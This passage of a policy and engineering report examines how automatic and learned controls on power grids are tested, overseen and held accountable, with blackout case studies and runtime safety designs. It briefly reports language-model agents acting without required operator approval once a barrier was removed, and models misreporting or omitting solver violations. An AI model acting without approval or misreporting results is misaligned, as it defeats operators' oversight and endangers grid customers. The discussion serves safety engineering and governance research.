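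A steady-state simulator like the one that trained Grid Mind would have left out most of this sequence. One that covered those seconds could still have been wrong about the equipment. The upper voltage limit on Spain's 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, notes that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, so the margin was at most 5 kilovolts. Many plants did not follow the rules on protection settings, so a simulator that took its settings from the rules would have kept some plants connected that in fact tripped.

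It could also have misjudged how plants respond to voltage. Most renewable plants in Spain kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their active power, according to EPRI (2025). A solar farm that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) would absorb only 10 after its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. For many years, Spain had required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. A modeller who assumed from the requirement that plants would respond to voltage would have simulated a safer grid than the real one. Some conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

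Small solar installations were even harder to represent. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted trade article, explains that such installations are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is acceptable. Many of their inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, tripped that day. A detector that monitored only transmission measurements could therefore have found nothing unusual while small generators were already disconnecting.

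An adversarial search might have found the danger if its simulator had contained the real protection settings, because a small rise in voltage was enough to disconnect plants. With the settings from the rules, the simulator would not have matched the real grid, and a formal proof based on those settings, though valid, would not have applied to it. This does not show what a learned tool would have done that day, which would also have depended on the equipment it controlled. In Spain, for example, people switched the reactors that lower voltage by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

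Engineers can now add only part of the event to their tests. Digital Substation reports that there were too few PMUs to fully reconstruct the oscillations that preceded it. Spain also revised its rules on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, as pv Europe reports. An exact replay would therefore test a tool under the old rules, so engineers would also have to simulate the same disturbance under the new ones.

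### Older controls had gaps too

Supporters of learned tools can fairly object that nobody proved the older controls safe in every condition. AGC ran for about seventy years before Simpson-Porco published his stability analysis, and the single-fault tests for a remedial action scheme don't cover two faults at once. Engineers tested these controls against a list of design conditions, and the controls sometimes failed in conditions outside that list. In the Iberian blackout, for example, automatic load shedding operated in both Spain and Portugal, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

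The objection is right that proof of safety in every condition is an unreasonable standard, but engineers can usually generalize from a test of an older control to conditions they did not test. If an under-frequency relay set to 59.3 hertz operates correctly at 59.2, an engineer can expect it to operate at 59.1 as well. A neural network that chooses good setpoints at 80 and 100 per cent of normal demand may still choose bad ones at 90. An engineer can also find gaps in a written rule by reading it. Before the blackout, anyone reading the load-shedding rules could have seen that they responded to low frequency and had no remedy for high voltage.

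A learned tool could have its own list of the range of loads, the grid layouts and the data faults it must handle. Engineers could then use proofs where the bounds are tight enough, searches and simulations elsewhere, and a detector that switches control to a conventional method when conditions fall outside the list. Both this list and the list for any conventional control on the same grid would also need to include equipment that doesn't behave as recorded, such as the Spanish plants with the wrong protection settings.

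## Who answers for an automatic action no operator approved

On 8 September 2011, a blackout that developed over 11 minutes cut off about 2.7 million customers in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California, Mexico. Relays and automatic schemes carried out nearly all the disconnections, including the one that finally separated San Diego from the grid to its north. No control-room operator approved that step, but regulators reached settlements with six organisations over their part in the blackout.

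### Eleven minutes in the Pacific Southwest

The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC traced the start to a maintenance error. A technician for the utility Arizona Public Service was isolating a capacitor bank on a 500-kilovolt line that carried power west towards San Diego. He wrote the completion time for step 6 of his instructions beside step 8, so he skipped the step that would have diverted current around the capacitors. The switch he was opening began to arc, and relays disconnected the line in 43 milliseconds.

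Most of the power moved to Path 44, a group of five lines that runs south into San Diego. The flow on that path rose from 1,293 to 2,362 megawatts. Much of the rest went through the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in south-eastern California. The load on two of its transformers at Coachella Valley jumped to 130 per cent of their normal rating. The district had set their relays to trip at about 127 per cent, and the relays disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds.

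A third transformer, at Ramon, lasted about four minutes longer because the district had mistakenly set its relay at 207 per cent instead of 120.

At San Onofre, between Los Angeles and San Diego, a separation scheme monitored the current on Path 44. It would disconnect San Diego if the current stayed above 8,000 amps.

| Time | Event | Approximate current on Path 44 (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 |
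| 15:28:16 | The Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | The Ramon transformer trips and local voltage collapses | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40–15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line trips, leaving the district's southern network supplied only through San Diego | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
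| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the line from San Diego to the district | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme separates San Diego | Path 44 opens |

The remedial action scheme protected a transformer at the district's end of the line from San Diego. It tripped generation to reduce the flow on that line, then tripped the line. But the generation had also been supplying the San Diego area, which had to replace it over Path 44. In the inquiry's simulation, tripping the line without tripping the generation brought the current on Path 44 down to 7,730 amps, so the San Onofre scheme might not have operated.

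Southern California Edison owned the San Onofre scheme and classed it as a "safety net" for extreme events. WECC's guideline called for a review of a safety net only if its unintended operation would cause a cascade or violate other performance standards. Judging that required a study, but none of the affected organisations, including Edison, had studied the scheme's effect on the wider grid. When the scheme operated, both nuclear units at San Onofre disconnected, and San Diego and Baja California lost power.

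Studies had also left out the Coachella Valley transformers. Their low-voltage side was at 92 kilovolts, below the 100-kilovolt level that generally marked equipment as part of the bulk grid, so neighbouring operators did not assess whether losing a distant line would overload them. Forty-four minutes before the blackout, the district's own software calculated that losing one transformer would push the other past its trip point. The control-room operator did not have the display open, and the alarm made no sound.

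### The penalties

The inquiry drew no conclusions about violations, but a separate investigation did, and it ended in settlements between July 2014 and May 2015. According to the National Law Review, investigators concluded that Arizona Public Service had not made a day-ahead study specific to 8 September and had not coordinated its day-ahead studies with its neighbours. The company agreed to pay $3.25 million without admitting or denying the violations.

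The Imperial Irrigation District agreed to a $12 million settlement. FindKnowDo's *FERC Approves Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* reports that the district had violated ten requirements in four standards on transmission operations and planning. CAISO agreed to a $6 million settlement and to report on its compliance twice a year for at least a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC, NERC and CAISO settle 2011 Southwest blackout claims* (2014).

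The largest of these penalties, $16 million, went to WECC, then the reliability coordinator for the western grid. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2015) concerned WECC's oversight of part of that grid. WECC had issued no directives during the 11 minutes. Its operator knew that the 500-kilovolt line had tripped, but Arizona Public Service had said the line would be back within minutes. The difference in voltage angle between the two ends of the line was actually too large to reconnect it safely.

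Southern California Edison and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency, reached the other two settlements.

The technician's mistake started the blackout, but the case against his employer was about its studies. WECC paid more than the companies whose relays disconnected the transformers. Penalty sizes depend partly on negotiation, so they don't measure fault precisely. Still, most of the known findings concern work that people should have done before the first line tripped.

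### Duties before the action

NERC's standards assign duties to organisations by function, and one organisation may have several functions. For an automatic scheme, the main ones are as follows.

| Function | What the organisation answers for |
|---|---|
| Owner of the scheme or relay | Its design, settings, maintenance and performance |
| Transmission operator | Studying the next day and the present state, and keeping its part of the grid within limits |
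| Reliability coordinator | Overseeing the wider grid, reviewing new schemes and ordering others to act |
| Planning coordinator | Coordinating plans and protection, and checking schemes again as the grid changes |

If a scheme trips a power plant at the wrong moment, investigators can ask who chose the setting, who reviewed the design and whose studies left out the scheme, without having to find a person who approved the trip. The review duties for remedial action schemes became much more explicit when PRC-012-2 took effect in 2021, ten years after the blackout.

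The control-room operator's responsibility is narrower. NERC requires these operators to hold its certification, and its standards require transmission operators and reliability coordinators to act, or direct others to act, to keep the grid reliable. Anyone who receives such an instruction, which may be to disconnect customers, must normally comply unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. After the 2003 blackout, the official US-Canadian task force recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, because an operator who fears a lawsuit may wait too long.

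In 2011 the operators had authority but lacked the information to use it well. CAISO's staff expected to have 30 minutes to bring Path 44 back within its limit, so they called on power plants that took 10 or 20 minutes to start. FERC and NERC concluded that by the last half-minute nobody could have acted quickly enough. Shedding load earlier might have prevented the separation, but that would have required a procedure and training built around the 8,000-amp threshold. Nobody had provided either, so it would have made little sense to blame the person on shift for not shedding load.

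### What customers can recover

Penalties don't compensate anyone for spoiled food or lost business. Of the $21.25 million that Arizona Public Service, the Imperial Irrigation District and CAISO agreed to pay, $14.25 million was for reliability improvements and $7 million went to the US Treasury and NERC.

A customer can sue, but a utility's tariff (its regulator-approved terms of service) often limits its liability. Tariffs commonly excuse ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain proved gross negligence, and the state's highest court upheld the jury's finding in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). Four years later, in *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, the same court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs in his building. The landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer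 for the stairway lighting, and the court did not want to extend liability to everyone the blackout had affected.

Some system operators have broader protection. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from being sued. A customer may therefore have no claim for damages even if ERCOT was careless.

These limits would matter for a learned control. If a utility connected an untested controller to its grid and the controller blacked out a city, a jury might well find the utility grossly negligent. If the utility had tested the controller carefully and it failed in a situation that nobody foresaw, the customers would probably bear their own losses. The same applies to a conventional relay, but a relay follows a written rule, and it is easier to show that an engineer should have foreseen what that rule would do.

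### When the rule comes from training

To explain the 2011 blackout, investigators reviewed more than 20 gigabytes of data and put over 100 events in order. They then rebuilt the sequence in a simulator and, by changing one thing at a time, found that the tripped generation in Mexico had made matters worse. They could do the same with a learned controller, rerunning it to confirm what it did, if its owner had saved the exact version of the model and the inputs it received.

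Fault would be harder to trace with a learned controller than with a relay. If a relay was set to 207 per cent instead of the intended 120, investigators can ask who entered the setting. If a learned controller fails to trip a power plant and a transmission corridor collapses, the utility may have supplied training data with too few outages of that kind, the vendor may have chosen a score that penalised unnecessary trips too heavily, or a third company's grid model may have contained an old protection setting.

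Investigators could correct the data, retrain the model and see if the failure disappeared. They would need to retrain it many times, with and without the correction, because one success could be luck. If the failure disappeared in six out of ten runs with the corrected data and in one out of ten without it, the data probably contributed. An engineer could use that result, but a court might find it hard to divide the damages on that basis.

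Vendor updates add another problem. Suppose a utility reviews version 12 of a controller, but the vendor then installs version 13, which trips the wrong plant. If the controller is part of a remedial action scheme, the utility would have to answer for running an unreviewed version. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require change management for connected systems. Mondaq (2026), in a legal guide for power generators, warns that change management may be difficult when models change frequently or run with little human oversight.

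A contract can require the vendor to announce updates, keep old versions and pay for some of the damage, but it can't transfer the utility's duties under NERC's standards. FERC's authority over reliability covers the users, owners and operators of the bulk grid, and a company that only sells software is normally none of these. A regulator would therefore pursue the utility, which would have to recover what it could from the vendor.

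Keeping a person in charge, as NERC advises, can shift the blame without improving the decision. In 2011 the Imperial Irrigation District's operator had a correct warning available for 44 minutes. The district could reasonably be expected to make sure someone saw it, and it now requires operators to keep those results on display. If a learned screening tool had dropped the same contingency, there would have been no warning to display. An operator who then approved a dangerous dispatch would have followed the procedure, but the approval would still carry the operator's name.

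A fairer test is what the operator could have checked in the time available. If a tool recommends switching a line and the operator has ten minutes and a working power-flow program, it is careless not to check the recommendation. An operator who has thirty seconds and sees only the recommendation can do little more than trust the tool or ignore it. In that case, responsibility belongs mainly with the people who chose the tool and designed the approval step.

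### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with some of this directly. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating electricity supply. According to Mondaq, high-risk status can bring requirements for conformity assessment, documentation and human oversight.

The Act leaves some doubt about which grid systems count as safety components. It defines a safety component as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A learned remedial action scheme would fit both descriptions. A learned replacement for AGC would probably fit the definition, but it may not fit the preamble, because balancing generation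 and demand is part of the grid's normal operation. A load forecast seems unlikely to fit either, even though a bad forecast can change a power plant's output.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A vendor would usually be the provider and a system operator the deployer. The provider must manage risks, document the design and build the system to keep logs. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A system operator that builds its own tool has both sets of duties, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider.

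Retraining does not always count as a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, the provider can describe the planned changes in the original assessment, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment. The twice-weekly updates to the voltage agent in Jiangsu might have qualified, but the provider would have had to specify in advance how far the agent's behaviour could change, which is difficult to do for a neural network.

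The human-oversight duty does not require a person to approve each action, but the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it safely. The measures must suit the risk, the system's degree of autonomy and how people use it. An AGC-like control with a suspend button could meet the duty fairly easily. A control that acts within a fraction of a second leaves no time to intervene, so its provider would have to argue that automatic limits and the ability to disable it beforehand are enough. When a system gives advice, the requirement on automation bias helps the operator because it makes the provider responsible for the design of the approval step.

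These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when they entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the category that includes electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery or lifts. A system in service before its date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a grid company that installs a tool in 2027 may not have to meet the duties for some time.

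### American regulators start with an inventory

The United States has no comparable law for AI in grid operations. In August 2026 Mondaq described a "regulatory vacuum" in which no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on the subject. Arizona's commission had opened an examination and asked utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

New York went further on 17 September, when the Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. This begins as an inventory, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission will compare the utilities' policies with accepted governance frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must then file twice a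 year, and that the commission will use the filings to decide what rules it needs.

New York defines an AI system broadly, as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this includes security-constrained dispatch and perhaps AGC. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A broad definition makes it harder for a utility to leave a system out by calling it ordinary software, but it could also make a few learned controllers hard to find in a long list of older programs.

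The uses utilities have mentioned so far are mostly inspection, outage prediction and customer service. The order may also reveal little about dispatch, because a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, runs the state's transmission grid and wholesale market under federal regulation.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state regulator for a similar review. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), they want details of each system, the level of human oversight and the use of outside vendors. Those details would help establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong, whereas the settlements over the 2011 blackout took up to three years and eight months.

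### Do existing duties already cover learned models?

There is a good argument that existing rules already cover automatic actions by AI. A transmission operator has to keep its grid within limits whatever software it uses, and the owner of a remedial action scheme has to get it reviewed whether its logic is a few relays or a neural network. Federal penalties can apply even to unintentional violations. The 2011 cases showed that regulators can hold organisations responsible for automatic actions without identifying anyone who approved them. Separate AI rules might only let a utility argue that the ordinary ones did not apply.

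Dennis DiBari of New York's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI systems in critical infrastructure "a new risk category". Mondaq treats it as an open question whether a reliability violation caused by an AI decision carries the same risk of enforcement as one caused by a person. It lists several grounds on which someone could sue, including product liability against the vendor for a defective algorithm and negligence against the generating company for inadequate testing. Standard insurance policies may exclude losses related to AI.

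The first argument seems right about who must answer to the regulator, but it is weaker on equipment and tools outside the existing categories. In 2011, these were the transformers below 100 kilovolts and the safety net that nobody had studied. Today, a learned tool that screens contingencies or ranks alarms could fall outside the categories because it is not a remedial action scheme and never sends a command.

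Existing duties also give little guidance on how much testing is enough. Arizona Public Service had not made a study for the day in question, so the failure was easy to describe. A utility with a learned controller could produce thousands of successful simulations, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for deciding whether they covered the right conditions. NERC could write one, but that would take time. PRC-012-2 took effect more than three years after FERC approved it. A requirement to save the model version and inputs behind each automatic action would be simpler to write, and investigators would need those records under any standard.

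## Whether learned models can meet the tests older controls passed

A regulator who wanted a testing standard for learned controls could start with the controls that already act alone. The table applies nine criteria to the main cases described so far. "Gap" marks a criterion that an older control did not fully meet while it had automatic authority. The damping controller has no gaps marked because it probably never had that authority outside trials.

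| Criterion | AGC | SCED | RAS | Pacific DC Intertie damping | Grid Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed or scale beyond people | Yes: signals all day to many plants | Yes: hundreds of plants at once | Yes: acts within a second | Yes: 60 adjustments a second | Weak: acts every five minutes |
| Bounded action | Yes: part of each plant's range | Yes: plant limits and ramp rates | Yes: a preset list | Yes: 125 megawatts either way | Yes: a fixed range of setpoints |
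| Stated conditions for acting | Yes: runs unless data are bad | Yes: runs on a schedule | Yes: arming and trigger | Yes: data and frequency checks | Partly: no stopping rule described |
| Predictable response | Yes for one area, less so for many | Yes: an auditor can check the answer | Gap: combinations of schemes | Mostly: a one-line formula | Doubtful outside tested conditions |
| Testing before service | Gap: no general stability analysis | Gap: ERCOT's market opened with a coding error | Gap: nobody studied San Onofre's wider effect | Yes, but only on a calm grid | Simulations and recorded snapshots |
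| Safe failure | Gap: plausible frozen data can mislead it | Mostly: old base points, with AGC's help | Mostly: covers single faults | Yes: ramps to zero | Possible: hold the last setpoints |
| Off switch | Yes | Yes | Gap: none during an event | Yes | Easy to provide |
| Independent review | Gap: mostly of results, afterwards | Gap: little before markets | Yes, with exceptions before 2021 | None reported for routine use | None reported |
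| Named owner | The balancing area | The system operator | The scheme's owner | Bonneville | The grid company |

None of the three older controls in service met every criterion, but all three did work too fast or too extensive for people, within fixed bounds, under stated conditions and for a named owner. Those four criteria look closest to being requirements, although three cases are too few to establish that. The damping controller also met all four, and did better than AGC on testing and safe failure, so meeting the criteria evidently does not guarantee authority.

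A learned model can meet some criteria directly. Software can cap its output, an operator can disconnect it and a utility can answer for it. Whether it meets the speed criterion depends on the task, and an emergency controller such as HADREC has a better case than Grid Mind. Stated conditions, safe failure and independent review take more engineering, because engineers have to build a detector and a fallback and keep each version fixed long enough to review it. It remains doubtful whether a learned model can respond predictably or be tested for rare events. Engineers have four main designs to address these shortfalls, all of which put something conventional between the model and the grid.

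### Checking a proposal with a solver

In the simplest design, software applies the learned model's proposal to a copy of the grid model. A power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and flows, then repeats the calculation for each contingency on a list. If every result is within limits, the software releases the command. Otherwise the equipment keeps its previous settings.

*Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a version for language models, in which one component runs the plan on a copy of the network and another checks that the plan fixed the original problem without causing new ones. Such a check needs a trusted solver for the quantity being checked, and *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) points out that no such solver exists for a wind forecast. Software can check that the forecast is physically possible and consistent with past data, but only later measurements show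 whether it was right. The same tutorial warns that a language model can misreport a correct solver result or leave out a violation, so the software that releases commands should read the solver's output directly.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested a barrier of this kind on a simulation of the Greek transmission network. The language model could only request tools from an approved list, and separate software blocked any action with side effects until an operator approved it. The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, and the barrier added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. With the barrier removed, all 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without getting it.

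That is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model instead of relying on its training or instructions. It is weaker evidence that the actions were wise, since an operator could still approve a bad one. The main model also failed about 6 per cent of its tasks.

### Moving an unsafe action to the nearest permitted one

A solver check can reject a proposal that needs only a small change. A safety filter instead looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal and carries it out.

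Suppose two plants must together supply 100 more megawatts, and a line that carries 166 megawatts has a limit of 200. Each extra megawatt from plant A adds 0.5 megawatts to the line, and each one from plant B adds 0.1. A learned controller proposes 70 megawatts from A and 30 from B. The predicted flow is

166 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 204 megawatts,

which is 4 over the limit. Moving one megawatt from A to B takes 0.4 off the line, so the filter has to move 10. The nearest permitted action is 60 from A and 40 from B, which puts the flow at exactly 200.

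A filter that allows flows right up to the limit depends on an exact grid model. If A's true factor is 0.55, the corrected action produces a flow of 203 megawatts and overloads the line. With a 2 per cent margin, the filter targets a flow of 196 megawatts and calls for 50 megawatts from each plant. The true flow is then 198.5 megawatts, which is within the limit. If A is the cheaper plant, the margin raises costs, much as N-1 security does.

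Sometimes no permitted action exists. If the line already carries 195 megawatts, even taking all 100 megawatts from plant B raises the flow to 205. The filter then needs another remedy, such as disconnecting customers, that someone has chosen in advance.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) defines the nearest action as the one that changes the fewest controls. But according to the appendix, the software replaces a rejected action with no action, so the tests probably measured the effect of a veto. On a simulated 14-bus grid with forced line outages, the policy survived an average of 50 of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it.

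The filter helped, but it did not provide the safety guarantee that the preprint claims. Average peak line loading was 114 per cent of the limit with the filter and 121 per cent without it. Only a version that also restricted the learned policy to high-level choices survived all 200 steps, with a peak of 85 per cent. On a larger grid of 118 buses, the unfiltered policy also survived every step, with almost the same peak loading as the full system. The preprint contains a leftover note about replacing its figures, so these numbers need independent confirmation.

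### Handing over to a conventional controller

The third design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, keeps a complete conventional controller ready to take over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robotics paper, describes a high-performance controller, a dependable fallback and a module that switches between them. The module switches to the fallback when the high-performance controller's action could be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

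*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback can be less efficient than the learned controller because it is there to keep the system safe. But it has to take over early enough. If frequency is falling by 0.1 hertz a second, the fallback needs two seconds to take effect, and frequency must not fall below 59.5 hertz, then the module has to switch by 59.7. If it switches at 59.5, frequency will reach 59.3 before the fallback takes effect.

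*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) applied the idea to AGC on a simulated 140-bus model of the north-eastern grid. A neural network trained on 12 hours of simulated AGC operation proposed outputs for 48 generators every tenth of a second. One check estimated line flows, and another simulated frequency over the next second and rejected any action that would lower it to the load-shedding threshold or change it too quickly. Conventional AGC took over whenever a proposal failed a check.

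The checks rejected 0.78 per cent of the learned controller's proposals in the main test, but 99.9 per cent when Shamseldein restored the grid's original inertia, which was higher than in training. Higher inertia makes frequency change more slowly and should make control easier, so the rejections suggest that the learned controller coped badly with an unfamiliar grid. The fallback, conventional AGC, kept frequency steady, but it had almost entirely replaced the learned controller.

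The learned controller also offered little benefit when it was working. It cut the accumulated area control error by more than 99 per cent, but conventional AGC's error was already close to zero because the simulation forced generation to match demand. The tests of line failures also provided little evidence, since the power-flow program found a solution for only one of 20.

The handover also protects only against problems the checks can detect. The frequency check treats the whole grid as a single generator, so it cannot detect regions swinging against each other. In this model, conventional AGC slightly improved the estimated damping of the main swing, while the learned controller left it no better than with no control. Shamseldein acknowledges that the check misses these swings and notes that the method for estimating damping does not fully capture the learned controller.

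Another kind of monitor measures the learned model's uncertainty. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a method that switches control of a local grid to a conventional optimisation when uncertainty passes a threshold. The method sets the threshold using cases where the learned controller did worse than a reference controller. If there are 200 such cases and the designer accepts missing 5 per cent, the threshold is set low enough to trigger the fallback in 190 of them. The miss rate will stay at 5 per cent only if future failures resemble those 200 cases.

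### Tuning or arming a conventional scheme

A learned model can also adjust only the settings of a conventional scheme, leaving the scheme's written rule to determine the action. PNNL developed this approach using the remedial action scheme at Jim Bridger, a coal-fired plant in Wyoming. The scheme's settings include coefficients that engineers derive from studies. PNNL's tool generates many grid conditions, simulates disturbances, uses machine learning to predict suitable coefficients and then validates them in further simulations.

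That division of labour suits the scheme at Jim Bridger, which responds in less than one cycle of the grid's frequency and uses two sets of triple-redundant equipment (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS*, 2009). A learned model that works beforehand does not have to match that speed or reliability. The scheme's settings also need to be restudied as the grid changes. *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* (2021) reports simulations showing that the scheme could keep the grid stable by tripping a mix of coal and wind plants. PNNL's *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability* lists the tool as available for licensing, but that does not establish that any utility relies on it.

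Limits on learned settings can be hard to choose because a change that reduces one risk can increase another. In the earlier corridor example, the scheme armed enough units to cover any flow above 900 megawatts, so a flow of 1,500 megawatts required three 200-megawatt units. If a learned model lowered the threshold to 850, the scheme would have to cover 650 megawatts, which takes four units. This would protect the corridor better, but a false action would remove 800 megawatts instead of 600. Reviewers would therefore have to test both ends of the permitted range.

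NERC's distinction between changing a setting and changing the logic may favour an offline version of this design, in which an engineer studies each new coefficient before entering it.

### Retraining and failures nobody listed

All four designs partly address the retraining problem. A reviewer could approve the filter or fallback once and let the utility update the learned model behind it, as long as each version passed a fixed test. If the test were automated, even a voltage agent updated 100 times a year could go through it.

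The learned model's quality would still matter. Shamseldein trained another network from scratch on the same full set of data, and the checks rejected 14 per cent of its proposals rather than 0.78 per cent. If a utility installed that network, AGC would take over in about one step in seven. An unexpected rise in the rejection rate would be a sensible reason to return to the previous version.

Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. If a bad version has a 2 per cent chance of passing and a utility tests 100 of them in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 87 per cent. The utility would need new test cases regularly, and the fallback would still have to work with any version that passed.

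Failures that nobody listed are harder to handle, because a filter enforces only the limits in its software. A filter may also check only one step ahead, as Malik's does. Each action can then stay within limits while the grid moves towards a state that no available action can correct. Malik suggests checking several steps ahead, which takes longer and relies more on the simulator.

Written rules have gaps too, but training can make a learned model more likely to take an action that a filter fails to forbid. This happens when the reward favours that action.

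### Many learned controllers at once

Showing that a filter protects one controller's part of the grid does not show that several such controllers are safe together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review about communication networks, calls proving joint safety a substantially harder problem because the safety case has to cover interactions as well as individual decisions. Retraining adds to the difficulty because any update to one controller could change the conditions the others face. Fifty learned controllers, each updated twice a week, would receive 5,200 updates a year.

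A new controller can even make an unchanged tool less reliable. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tested a fast screen for contingencies on a 300-bus grid. Its designers set it so that at most 15 per cent of the cases it cleared would be violations. After the grid switched to a different dispatch method, the rate rose to 16.6 per cent. Continuous auditing reduced it to 4.3 per cent, but 84 per cent of cases then needed the full calculation, so most of the time saving was lost. The new dispatch method was a conventional optimisation that ignored contingencies, so this problem is not unique to machine learning.

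*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), the RAND working paper mentioned earlier, examined interaction directly. In its model, generating companies choose how much power to produce, and companies that buy power for customers choose how much to take. Each company pursues its own interest, and all of them incur a penalty when supply and demand differ. Companies with AI can choose from every possible action, while the others can only make small changes to their current one. The team ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

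When only a few companies used AI, total welfare rose and stayed high. As more companies used it, welfare rose faster but then fell to a much lower level in a growing number of runs. All the companies occasionally made poor choices at random. A company limited to small changes could make only small mistakes, which others could offset, but a company with AI could make a mistake too large for its neighbours to correct.

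Tapia and colleagues also tried giving AI users faster decisions, more reliable communications or a greater tendency to pick the best option. None of these caused the decline. Restricting AI users to small changes prevented it, but final welfare was still about 60 times as far below zero as in the runs with few AI users. In the runs that collapsed, final welfare was about five times as far below zero as in the restricted runs.

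The result supports bounded action more than it counts against AI, because the same decline appeared when the team gave every company the full range of choices, as in the game it had adapted. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and its random mistakes may not resemble those of a real controller. RAND had not put the paper through formal peer review, and the team could not fully reproduce the earlier results it built on. The simulation gives a reason to test learned controllers together, but it doesn't estimate how many a real grid could hold.

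### The case for a staged path

Many engineers would expect a learned control to gain authority in stages. It would run offline on simulated or recorded data, then in shadow mode, then as an advisory tool, and finally in a closed loop with tight bounds that widen as evidence accumulates.

Some precedents fit a gradual expansion of authority well. Economic dispatch began as charts that people read before telephoning power stations, and only later sent signals to plants. Bonneville's damping controller went from shadow mode to a tightly limited closed loop, and later to wider limits. Bonneville's voltage scheme started in a backup role before WECC approved it for a larger one. State Grid's prototype in Jiangsu was probably advisory, and the company planned to follow it with a closed-loop pilot in one small zone.

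The path also makes engineering sense because each stage can reveal faults that the previous one could not. RAND similarly recommends that regulators create sandboxes where companies can test AI before using it on the grid.

### The case against it

Sceptics can answer that these examples do not follow a common path. A RAS acts too fast for an advisory stage, so it gains authority through studies and review. Digital AGC replaced analogue controllers that already had automatic authority, so the question of whether to grant that authority was already settled.

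More sophisticated controls do not necessarily have more authority either. Shamseldein proposes a scale of grid autonomy that places AGC at level 1 and real-time SCED, with a person approving the results, at level 2, yet nobody approves AGC's individual signals. PJM's operators still approve dispatch after decades of experience, while ERCOT's published rules do not require operator approval. An advisory stage can therefore be permanent, and whether it ends may depend more on an organisation's rules than on the technology.

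The precedents are also a biased sample. AGC, SCED and RAS are well known because they succeeded, while abandoned controls leave fewer records. The damping controller is an exception, since it passed through most of the stages and then apparently went no further. Learned models face a further obstacle because AGC and SCED already work. The older controls mostly replaced slow manual work or dealt with events that people could not handle. A learned replacement has to improve on a working control enough to justify the testing.

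Finally, evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. A model's good record as an advisory tool is partly due to the operators who rejected its bad suggestions. If the utility then retrains it, even the record of the model's suggestions comes from an earlier version.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the staged path need a learned control that completes it. They would have to publish results from a closed-loop pilot on a real grid, including rejected actions and fallbacks, and compare the learned control with a well-tuned conventional one. The pilot would have to include stressed conditions or a convincing substitute for them. They would also have to disconnect the learned controller at the worst moment and show that the fallback works, then repeat the main tests after retraining and with other learned controllers nearby.

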